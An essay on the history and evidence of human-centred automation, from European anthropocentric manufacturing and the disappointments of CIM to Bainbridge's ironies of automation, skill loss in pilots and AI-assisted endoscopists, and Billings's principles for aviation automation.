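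According to CORDIS, these demonstrations proved that the approach was flexible and robust, but the entry has no figures for output, cost or quality. According to the entry, companies installing such a system would have to change their organisation, culture, training and finances significantly. The partners expected to sell products based on the work during 1990. CORDIS reports that a related ESPRIT project on a flexible assembly cell ended early because its main contractor withdrew.

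The European Commission's forecasting unit, FAST, then paid for a broad study of "anthropocentric production systems". Lehner, in *Anthropocentric production systems*, defined the term as computer-aided production based strongly on skilled work and human decisions, combined with the most advanced technology. One purpose of the study, according to Cheshire Henbury's *FAST*, was to persuade ESPRIT to adopt human-centred technology as the European approach to computers in manufacturing. The study drew on teams from the United States, Japan and every Community country except Luxembourg.

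Kovacs and Moniz reproduce this programme's results from five companies that had applied anthropocentric principles. The time from order to delivery fell by 50% to 80%, and stocks by 15% to 50%. Three companies reported production costs, which fell by 10% at Felten & Guilleaume, 25% at Volvo and 75% at Sealectro. Sealectro is probably the Portsmouth connector factory from ESPRIT 1217, so the 75% reduction may be a result of that project.

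These are selected successes without comparison plants, so we can't tell which change caused the improvement. A company that groups its machines by product will usually cut delivery times and stocks even if nobody's job becomes more skilled, because parts no longer cross the factory and wait in a queue at each department. The regrouping might account for most of the improvement.

Human-centred design did not spread far. Brödner and Oehlke say that the big European technology programmes made very few attempts to include it, and that much of the knowledge was lost because the responsible policy departments did not work together. Some governments and influential employers' associations also resisted, fearing limits on management's right to decide. In *The Development of user-centered advanced manufacturing technology*, Corbett (1996) surveyed CNC machine makers in Britain, Germany and Japan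 and found that they still shared an essentially technocentric view of good design, although their customers differed.

### Why computer-integrated manufacturing disappointed

CIM did not do well either. In *From Taylorism to competence-based production*, Brödner (2007) describes its rise and fall within the 1980s. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Design of Production Systems* says that companies investing in modern production technology often fell far short of the improvements they had expected, and attributes this to problems with technology, organisation and training.

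Yamazaki's nearly empty factory worked technically but was a poor investment. Kaplan reported that it had saved $6.9 million after two years, of which $3.9 million came from a one-time reduction in stocks. The remaining savings were about $1.5 million a year, and at that rate Yamazaki would need more than seven further years to recover the rest of its $18 million investment. The return was poor for reasons unrelated to tacit skill: the equipment was very expensive, and even dismissing nearly everyone saves little if wages were a modest part of the cost.

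The human-centred explanation fits better with a comparison by Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard, who studied flexible manufacturing systems in American and Japanese metalworking in the mid-1980s. Kovacs and Moniz reproduce his averages.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Machines per system | 7 | 6 |
| Years to develop the system | 2.5 to 3 | 1.25 to 1.75 |
| Different parts made | 10 | 93 |
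| New parts introduced each year | 1 | 22 |
| Hours of metal-cutting per day | 8.3 | 20.2 |

The American companies had bought flexible machines and used them to make the same few parts in large numbers. Jaikumar blamed management rather than the technology. In the American plants, operators with limited training had replaced skilled machinists and were not allowed to change procedures. In the Japanese plants, small teams of highly skilled people wrote and changed the programs themselves.

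This is close to what Cooley and Rosenbrock predicted, but it also supports the case for the unmanned plant. The Japanese machines cut metal for 20.2 hours a day, longer than two eight-hour shifts, so they also ran at night. The skilled teams seem to have made the systems reliable enough to run unattended. Their skill may not have been the craft knowledge that Cooley wanted to protect. Attewell and colleagues say that Japanese and European companies put even graduate engineers in charge of automated equipment, while American companies saw automation mainly as a way to employ fewer and lower-paid people.

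Car assembly suggests another explanation. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) compared a conventional General Motors plant at Framingham, Massachusetts, with NUMMI, a former General Motors factory in California that Toyota ran with many of the old workers. Framingham needed 31 hours of labour for a standard set of assembly tasks. NUMMI needed 19 and had about a third as many defects, although its automation was not especially advanced. NUMMI's workers could stop the line and suggest improvements, but they followed strictly standardised procedures in short cycles, which was far from the kind of work Rosenbrock had in mind. A company could therefore outperform the technocentric plants through good organisation while leaving workers little freedom over how they did each task.

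To isolate the effect of skill, Toby Wall, Martin Corbett and colleagues changed operators' jobs at a British electronics manufacturer but left the machines the same (*Advanced Manufacturing Technology, Work Design, and Performance*, 1990). Operators began to handle many of the faults they had previously called specialists to deal with. Stoppages fell on machines with frequent and varied problems, though not much on those that ran smoothly, and the operators found the work more satisfying. Later analysis suggested that they had learned to prevent faults, not just repair them sooner.

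This is better evidence for the human-centred case than anything from ESPRIT 1217, but it supports only the narrower claim that skilled operators with authority to act are worth having where work is variable. It doesn't show that their absence caused the failure of CIM, which also suffered from high prices, immature software and managers who bought flexibility they did not use. Siemens opened an electronics factory in Amberg, Germany, in 1989, with much the same aims as CIM. By 2014 the company reported that output had risen eightfold with roughly the same number of employees, about 1,200, and that defects had fallen from about 500 per million to 12. CIM apparently needed, among other things, another twenty years of progress in computing.

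### Good work for its own sake

Cooley and Rosenbrock would have objected to a deskilled plant even if the evidence had shown it to be just as productive. Rauner and colleagues give the reason most directly. They regard work as one of the main ways in which people express themselves and develop, so they judge a workplace partly by how much people can learn there. For them, handing a task to a machine is not always a relief, as it would be if work were only a burden.

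The same paper objects to leftover allocation, for which it uses the German word *Restarbeit* (leftover work). The objection is stronger against a half-automated plant, where people feed and clean machines because nobody has yet found a cheap robot for the job, than against an unmanned plant, which has no bad jobs. Anyone defending the machinist against the unmanned plant has to argue that the loss of good jobs outweighs the benefit of eliminating bad ones, and some factory jobs are dangerous or miserable enough to make that doubtful.

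The argument also favours some workers over others. A factory that relies on skilled machinists has few jobs for people without an apprenticeship, while a deskilled factory can employ them after a few days of training. Kovacs and Moniz, who support anthropocentric production, concede that it improves life for people who have jobs and can spread while unemployment rises.

Skilled work may still be valuable in itself, but that value is one among several, and somebody has to pay for it. A company facing cheaper competitors can rarely do so for long unless the skill also earns money, which is why advocates of human-centred factories tried so hard to show that it did.

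### Industry 5.0 and the factories that run in the dark

The European Commission returned to the idea in 2021, when its paper *Industry 5.0*, by Maija Breque, Lars De Nul and Athanasios Petridis, proposed that European industry become human-centric, sustainable and resilient. The name is a response to Industry 4.0, a German programme from 2011 for networking machines and products, which the Commission thought had paid too little attention to people. *Industry 5.0* says companies should adapt technology to workers instead of asking workers to keep adapting to it.

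That sentence fits Rosenbrock's views, but Industry 5.0 is much looser than his project. It gives no rule about who writes the program or who may change it, and a company could satisfy much of it with safer robots and better seating. In the title of his 1996 article on machine-tool makers, Corbett asked whether user-centred technology was "new design practice or new marketing rhetoric", and the same question could be asked of Industry 5.0. Paul Kidd, who wrote the research recommendations for the FAST study, remarks on the website of his consultancy, Cheshire Henbury, that the idea keeps returning under different names while few people manage to embrace it.

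Some companies have now built the unmanned factory, or something close to it. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to make robots since 2001, reportedly leaving them unsupervised for weeks at a time. Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024. The company says the plant runs around the clock, can make about ten million phones a year, and needs people mainly to maintain and improve the equipment. People call such plants "dark factories" because the machines don't need the lights on. China is installing far more robots than the planners of the 1980s ever saw. It added 295,000 in 2024 alone, according to the International Federation of Robotics, while all the factories in Europe had 344,000 at the end of 2008, by Moniz's figure.

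The strongest version of the critics' prediction, that a factory could not succeed without skilled workers on the floor, was wrong. However, the successful dark factories make a narrow range of products in large numbers, and their engineers can often redesign the product to suit the robots. Skilled people still deal with new models and unusual faults, but they are engineers and technicians, and there are fewer of them.

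Companies still automate too much when the product or the process is changing. In 2018 Tesla, working in the old NUMMI plant in California, fell far behind its production targets for a new car, partly because it had automated tasks that robots did badly, such as handling soft and flexible parts. It removed some machines and put people back on the line. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that excessive automation had been a mistake and that humans were underrated.

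## The case against automating all that can be automated, 1980 to 1983

While engineers in Britain and Germany were defending the machinist's role, two researchers working at NASA were asking how automation would affect airline pilots. Cheap microprocessors had made it practical to automate much of what crews did by hand. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that engineers should ask whether a function ought to be automated, rather than whether it could be.

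Wiener and Curry accepted that automation had made flying safer. Their best example was the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. Congress made it mandatory in 1974, and accidents in which aircraft struck terrain then fell sharply in the United States and worldwide. Pilots complained about its frequent false alarms. Wiener and Curry agreed that these were annoying and potentially dangerous, but still thought the system well worth having.

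They counted warnings such as the ground proximity warning as automation because a machine takes over the job of monitoring the pilot. Designers can instead automate the flying and have the pilot monitor the machine. Fitts and his co-authors had recommended in 1951 that machines monitor people, as the ground proximity warning does.

The economic case for automation was also strong. Jet fuel rose from about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 to 70 cents by the end of 1979. Wiener and Curry cited an analysis of one major American airline in which a 3% saving in fuel could raise profits by 23%. (This implies that the airline spent nearly eight times its profit on fuel.) They thought automation could easily save 3% by finding more efficient climbs, descents and routes.

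Wiener and Curry questioned the assumption that designers could remove human error by removing human tasks. People still have to set up and monitor the equipment, and they make mistakes at both. One crew entered its starting position as a northern latitude when the aircraft was in the southern hemisphere. Neither the crew nor the navigation computer detected the error until after takeoff, and the aircraft had to turn back. Wiener and Curry suspected that cockpit automation might already have gone beyond the best level.

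### Two crashes

In March 1979 a Nord 262, a small twin-propeller airliner, took off from Los Angeles and headed west over the Pacific. If an engine fails, its propeller creates drag until the blades are turned edge-on to the wind, which pilots call feathering. A crew in a hurry may shut down the wrong engine. To prevent this, the Nord had a device that sensed a loss of power during takeoff and automatically feathered the propeller on that side.

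Shortly after the crew raised the landing gear, the device feathered the right propeller because a hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism had broken. The right engine had not lost power. The crew had to secure the right engine, add power on the left, adjust the controls and climb to a safe height before returning. Instead, they shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, which came down in the sea with loss of life. Investigators later learned that false activations were not unusual on this type of aircraft.

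The device had thus triggered the error its designers wanted to prevent. It took over one step of the emergency response but left the crew to work out what had happened and complete the response. The accident doesn't show that the device was a bad idea overall, since nobody counted how often it had stopped a crew from choosing the wrong engine.

The other crash involved no difficult flying. On a clear night in December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami when a light that should have confirmed the position of the landing gear failed to come on. Air traffic control sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet, and the autopilot flew while the crew investigated. The captain and first officer took out the bulb assembly to check it and had trouble putting it back together.

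Meanwhile, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. The instruments showed the descent, and a chime, audible on the cockpit recording, warned of the change in height. A radar operator in Miami saw the falling altitude and asked the crew an ambiguous question. None of this drew the pilots' attention to their height, and they flew into the ground.

One response to the failure of monitoring was to add a ground proximity warning, which is aimed at this kind of accident. But alarms cause problems of their own. During a takeoff in Denver, the control column shook to warn the crew that the aircraft was about to stall. The warning was false, but the pilots believed it, braked and ran off the end of the runway. In another case, a captain continued an approach through three justified ground proximity warnings and crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast. Wiener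 and Curry noted that automating the Denver crew's decision would have put it "in the hands of some distant software designer".

Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry did not want to halt cockpit automation. In their guidelines, they asked designers to make automatic systems easy to interpret and to keep the crew's workload from peaking too high, and they asked airlines to train and evaluate pilots as monitors. Charles Billings later developed similar ideas into his principles for aviation automation.

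### How the problems produce one another

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how each of the problems Wiener and Curry had described leads to the next. She wrote mainly about process plants, where a computer keeps conditions steady and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. The main irony she identified was that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

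Her argument starts with the tasks left over after automation. Designers who distrust operators still rely on them for the tasks the designers cannot automate, so operators get an arbitrary collection of jobs with little support. Operators also have to deal with the designers' mistakes.

Operators also lose their skill at controlling the process by hand. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. After years of watching an automatic controller, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. When the process responds oddly, that person can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the control.

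Operators also lose their knowledge of the process. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Like the critics of the unmanned factory, Bainbridge feared that the next generation of operators would never acquire the skills that former manual operators still had.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes even an expert time to learn. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behaviour. An operator who has to take over at once has only the little information visible at a glance.

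Once a process is automated, the operator's main job is to watch for rare faults. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect faults, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a computer decides faster than a person can and uses more information, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens.

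Finally, the operator usually takes over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. The operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be less skilled and busier. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it, as the controller in the invented chemical plant did by slowly closing the cooling valve.

### Remedies, some of them automatic

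Several of Bainbridge's remedies involve more automation. If shutting a plant down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Because an aircraft can't simply shut down in flight, its crew needs responses practised so thoroughly on a realistic simulator that they give the crew time to think.

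To preserve skills, she suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If managers rejected this, they would have to provide simulators. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators should also practise general problem-solving strategies.

For monitoring, Bainbridge recommended alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", and automatic systems that fail obviously. Wiener and Curry had described a less obvious failure, in which the autopilot of a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic disconnected so gently that the crew did not act until the aircraft was in a steep spiral. It lost 30,000 feet before they recovered.

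Bainbridge argued that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if another method is technically more efficient. This gives up some of the benefit of automation to make supervision possible, and is worth doing only if the operator can then catch mistakes that matter.

Bainbridge saw that the remedies could backfire. Too many alarms confuse people, and Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and cautions on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the larger 747. A display that is effortless to understand may teach operators little about the plant, because people remember best what they have had to think about. She also warned that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, since its operators would get the least practice.

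### Testing the chain

Bainbridge drew on earlier experiments and studies of operators, but nobody had tested her chain of reasoning as a whole. Later evidence has supported some parts of it more than others.

Her claim about leftover tasks is about designers' habits, so the evidence comes mostly from workplaces. Hollnagel and Dekker recount a study of anaesthetic teams who used a new system to monitor patients during heart operations. Before every operation, the teams had to identify which sensor fed which channel, label and zero the channels, and set up a screen that let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They called this the "normal" screen, although the equipment never produced it without this work. The case shows that designers can leave people with awkward new tasks, but not how often they do.

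Psychologists have tested more directly what happens when operators lose their picture of the current situation. This loss contributes to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people respond more slowly or less well when they must take over a task they have only been watching. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, and then made the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Long-term skill decay can't easily explain this result, because the experiment was too short for skills to fade.

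Endsley and David Kaber followed this up in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested thirty people on a simulated control task. Letting the computer carry out decisions improved performance while everything worked, but made people worse at recovering from failures. People were more aware of the situation when the computer chose among the options for them, so automation did not always reduce awareness.

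### What pilots forget

Stephen Casner of NASA led a study of skill loss in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (a flight director shows the pilot which way to steer). The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and handling the controls nevertheless remained strong. Casner told Inside Science that people tend to keep such skills once they have learned them well, like riding a bike.

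The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. About every two minutes, Casner's team also asked them what they were thinking. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Performance on the thinking tasks was associated with how often pilots' minds wandered while they used automation. These results support Bainbridge's arguments about monitoring and knowledge, but this study of 16 volunteers doesn't establish that wandering attention caused the errors.

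Later studies of airline pilots partly support her claim about manual skill. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had 57 Airbus pilots with very different levels of practice fly a 45-minute approach and landing scenario. Their performance differed significantly with practice and training. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report a later study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Pilots who practise more may differ in other ways, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of practice. Together, the studies suggest that handling skills last longer than thinking skills but still benefit from use.

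By 1980, an airline training manager had told Wiener and Curry that good first officers became inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The airline had to double part of their training time when they moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

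*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for marking suspicious growths on the screen. After its introduction, the tool was on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

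The study was observational, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as we would expect if those high rates were partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

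On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before AI, though not significantly so after adjustment. The patients or working conditions might have changed, or the tool might have only partly compensated for less attentive doctors.

Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues say, when discounting other influences, that such doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a short time. The researchers suggest that regular users of AI become less motivated and focused when it is off. This would be a problem of attention, which might be much quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

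*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens when doctors stop using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. It counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

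| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before they first used it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a modest decline, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely. However, the trial was small, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

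Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once people stop using the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study, which is weak support for a general claim that AI deskills doctors.

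### Paying for practice

Some regulators now require a version of the hands-on practice Bainbridge proposed. According to Gan and Gan, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations, but in 2016 government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

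Gan and Gan, who are interested in how people check AI's work, suggest why organisations let practice lapse even when they can foresee the loss of skill. In their model, staff and an automatic checker look for errors together. Replacing a weak checker with a very good one raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3%. Human skill then adds less from day to day, so the organisation stops paying for routine practice. If the checker fails, staff at first catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the organisation with the weaker checker.

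Retraining after the failure comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose staff lose 10% of their ability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. They must begin with 1.37 times the ability they need, because three 10% losses reduce 1.37 to 1. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and do not measure any real organisation. The better checker also lowers the total expected cost, so letting skills fade can be reasonable unless the organisation must meet a minimum standard during failures and has no other protection.

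### The fall in accidents

The obvious reply to all these critics is that flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that airline passengers' worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

This is strong evidence that automation did not make flying more dangerous overall. It also counts against Wiener and Curry's suspicion that automation had already gone too far by 1980, since airlines went on to automate much more and the risk kept falling. But better engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and crew training also reduced accidents over the same period, so we cannot credit automation with the whole improvement.

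We also can't tell from the trend whether the mechanisms Bainbridge described are real. In a hypothetical case, an automatic system might prevent 90 of every 100 accidents but cause five new ones by leaving operators unprepared. Accidents would fall from 100 to 15, so installing the system would clearly be right, but a better design might also prevent the five new ones. Bainbridge's argument is mostly about those five, and it matters more as the other accidents disappear.

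### The field's own remedies

In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker apply Bainbridge's idea to the specialists who quote her. They define an irony as a solution that makes the problem worse, and find ironies in all the usual ways of dealing with unreliable operators: training, procedures, design and automation.

They argue that training often teaches people only what a job requires, which leaves them unable to handle anything else. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software that could push the nose down. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no additional training. The pilots did not know that the software existed, and two of the aircraft crashed.

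Procedures can describe only the work their writers imagined, so in unusual situations breaking them is sometimes safer than following them. Bainbridge had already remarked that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Automation adds to the problem because a program accepts only the inputs its designer defined. For the system to work, the operator has to behave as predictably as a machine, but when it fails, the operator has to improvise.

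This is a useful warning against treating training or a better display as a complete answer, but a weaker argument against using them. The 737 MAX pilots lacked training and information, which suggests they needed more of both. Variation in what people do can also cause accidents, as it did when the Nord crew shut down the working engine. Hollnagel and Dekker acknowledge that variation must stay within acceptable limits, and training and procedures are two of the main ways to keep it there.

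They advise finding out how people really do a job before redesigning it. Along with the usual task analysis, they ask workers what obstacles management puts in their way, and "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do" to get the equipment to work.

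## Human-centred automation as an aviation doctrine, 1989 to 1997

By the end of the 1980s American airlines shared some of Wiener and Curry's doubts. In 1989 their trade body, the Air Transport Association, issued a national plan for improving flight safety through human factors, with aircraft automation as its first item. The airlines wrote that in the 1970s and early 1980s people had thought it appropriate to automate as much as possible, expecting less work for pilots and greater safety. Many of those benefits had followed, but accidents and incidents had made the airlines question whether the maximum available automation was always appropriate. Their fundamental concern was "the lack of a scientifically based philosophy of automation" that would show which tasks to give to the pilot and which to the machine.

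According to MITRE's *Lessons Lost* (2021), Edwards had already raised this complaint in 1976, listing unclear philosophies of the partnership between people and machines among six problems with aircraft automation. This time, Charles Billings, a physician at NASA's Ames Research Center who had spent 35 years working with pilots, controllers and manufacturers, took up the work. His *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) offered the kind of philosophy the airlines had asked for.

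The safety record gave no obvious reason to worry. Highly automated airliners with two pilots instead of three had been flying for ten years, and American accident rates had stayed level or fallen. The Boeing 757 and 767 had had one fatal accident between them. At a NASA meeting in October 1989, Stoll of Boeing presented a chart of accidents caused by crews, included in the talks Morello (1990) compiled as *Aviation Safety/Automation Program Conference*. The rate was more than ten times as high on the old 707 as on the 757 and 767. Neither the chart nor the long-term fall in accidents can isolate the effect of automation, and the 727 had a better record than the newer 747.

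Billings gave two reasons for acting anyway. One was that forecasters expected passenger numbers to grow by 75% by the end of the century. If flights grew in proportion, the accident rate would have to fall by 43% to keep the number of crashes constant. The other was a new kind of accident, in which automation failed, or worked as designed but at the wrong moment, and the pilots did not catch it.

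In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit began their takeoff without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. An automatic warning failed to sound, and 154 people died in the crash. A year later, a Delta crew at Dallas made the same mistake, and again the warning failed. Designers had meant the warning to back up the crew's checklist, but Billings thought that years of dependable service might have led pilots to rely mainly on it.

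### From responsibility to predictability

Billings defined human-centred automation as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives". He regarded automation as a tool, even if it had some intelligence of its own. His principles form a chain:

1. The pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight.
2. The pilot must therefore be in command.
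3. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved.
4. To be involved, the pilot must be informed.
5. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation.
6. The automation must therefore be predictable.
7. The automation must also be able to monitor the pilot.
8. Pilot and automation must each know what the other intends.

Billings called the pilot's authority an axiom and the later principles its corollaries, which makes the doctrine look more deductive than it is. The law makes the pilot responsible, and American regulations also give the captain almost unlimited authority to carry out that responsibility. This becomes a rule for designers only if we add that nobody should answer for something they cannot control. Most people would accept that premise, but it can be met either by designers giving the pilot more authority or by lawmakers giving the pilot less responsibility. Billings considered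 only the first option, because he and the airlines assumed that people would go on managing the aviation system.

Command does not imply involvement either, since a ship's captain is still in command while asleep. The inference needs the psychological premise that people who have only been watching take over badly. Bainbridge had argued this in 1983, and the experiments by Endsley and Kiris later supported it. Billings suggested that automation might propose an action and wait for the pilot's consent, instead of acting unless the pilot objected. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep the consent from becoming a formality.

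The need for information follows more directly, because a pilot who knows nothing about the flight can only guess. If automation does much of the flying and can fail, the pilot also needs to know how well it is working. But this doesn't settle how much information to give. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outermost right engine lost power. The autopilot couldn't use the rudder, so it held the left wing down to compensate while the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell 31,500 feet before he regained control. Investigators concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. Yet Billings noted that the crew had missed several visible indications that the autopilot was working at its limits. He advised designers to show less information, provided it was the right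 information for the moment.

Monitoring requires predictability because a pilot can recognise a fault only by comparing what the automation does with what it should do. But the pilot mostly needs to predict how the aircraft will behave. A pilot can check a navigation computer against a radio beacon, for example, without knowing how the computer reached its answer.

The principle that the automation should monitor the pilot rests on the fact that people make mistakes, not on the pilot's responsibility. Fitts and his co-authors made the same recommendation in 1951. Such monitoring can conflict with the pilot's command if the machine may act on what it finds. Billings wanted the automation to warn a pilot who approached the aircraft's limits, and to block the pilot only for compelling reasons. Airbus and Boeing designed their flight controls differently on whether the automation could block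 the pilot.

Each side needs to know the other's intentions because the same action can be right or wrong depending on its purpose. A pilot who releases the cabin pressure by hand may be clearing smoke, but has more likely made a mistake. A pilot who decides to do nothing looks like one who has failed to act. Billings extended the point to air traffic control, citing incident reports in which about a third of in-flight emergencies led to a further problem, usually for other aircraft. He thought sharing intentions would have prevented some of these problems, though the reports could not prove it.

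### Attributes that conflict

Billings also listed ten attributes that good automation should have. Following a suggestion by Delmar Fadden of Boeing, he arranged them in pairs, because more of one attribute often means less of its partner.

| Attribute | Its partner |
|---|---|
| Accountable: explains its decisions when the pilot asks | Subordinate: never takes command, except in situations agreed beforehand |
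| Predictable: behaves as experience leads the pilot to expect | Adaptable: offers a range of ways to control the aircraft as circumstances change |
| Comprehensible: simple enough for the pilot to understand | Flexible: suits pilots with different experience and habits |
| Dependable: does what the pilot orders, every time | Informative: tells the pilot what it is doing and whether there are problems |
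| Error-resistant: makes mistakes harder to commit | Error-tolerant: catches mistakes or limits their effects |

Error resistance and error tolerance don't really conflict, as Billings acknowledged, and designers should want both. The other pairs can force a choice. Predictability and adaptability, for example, can conflict in an autopilot function called control wheel steering. Normally, when a pilot pulls back on the control column, this moves the aircraft's control surfaces. In control wheel steering, the autopilot stays on and treats the movement as a command to raise the nose at a certain rate. This makes the autopilot more adaptable, because pilots can steer by hand without giving up its help.

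In 1976 the crew of a wide-body airliner reported landing without noticing that this function was still on. Ten to twenty feet above the runway, the aircraft seemed to hang in the air with its nose 14 degrees up, and the tail struck the runway. The pilot's movements did not have their usual effect, so an option meant to help had made the aircraft less predictable. Some airlines disabled the function on new aircraft, giving up adaptability to regain predictability. A display that made the setting impossible to miss could have preserved both, although a pilot has little attention to spare for a display in the last seconds before landing.

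Automation also has to look predictable to the pilot. Some autopilots levelled off correctly at a chosen height but approached it so fast that pilots doubted the aircraft would stop climbing. The pilots slowed the climb to be safe, which cancelled the levelling-off.

Accountability matters most when automation acts without the pilots' approval. In one of the talks that Morello compiled, Oldale of Douglas Aircraft described an electrical fault that took a DC-10 crew 13 to 16 steps to handle. On the newer MD-11, the automation handled it without any action by the crew. Pilots could check a diagram to see what the automation had done and, if necessary, undo it by switching to manual control. But Billings worried that as such systems multiplied, pilots would lose track of the aircraft's state even if the automation reported each action to them.

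Billings gave no formula for weighing the attributes. He told designers to test the whole system with pilots of varying skill, and to decide doubtful cases in favour of keeping the operator in the loop. The second instruction helps a designer choose between two displays, but it is a policy rather than a finding, and it could lead to worse results where the automation is much more reliable than the pilot.

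### The wider doctrine of 1996 and 1997

The 1991 report was about aircraft and covered air traffic control only where it affected them. Billings (1996), in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, extended the principles to the automation of air traffic management. He also diagnosed the problems with automation more sharply, tracing them to complexity, autonomy, coupling and opacity. Coupling means parts of a system depend on one another, so a change to one can have unexpected effects elsewhere. Opacity means operators get too little feedback to see what the automation is doing. Other researchers were by then studying the "automation surprises" that resulted. As a remedy, Billings put more emphasis on communication and cooperation between people and machines.

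In his 1997 book, Billings argued that the same problems occur in other fast-changing fields. That year he also told a workshop of computer scientists that people are entirely responsible for the outcomes of the systems they operate. He concluded that they must have full authority over those systems. His premise is much less secure for operators in general than for airline captains, whose responsibility is written into law. In a factory or a hospital, the law may divide responsibility among the operator, the employer and the manufacturer. Where it does, the argument supports giving each of them some information and control, but no longer shows that the operator must have all of it.

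### An aircraft without a pilot

Billings wrote that a fully autonomous, robotic system is not human-centred, because people have no critical role in it once it has been designed. Excluding such systems by definition was a harmless way to limit his subject, since airliners of the time all relied on both pilots and automation, but it is not an argument for keeping pilots.

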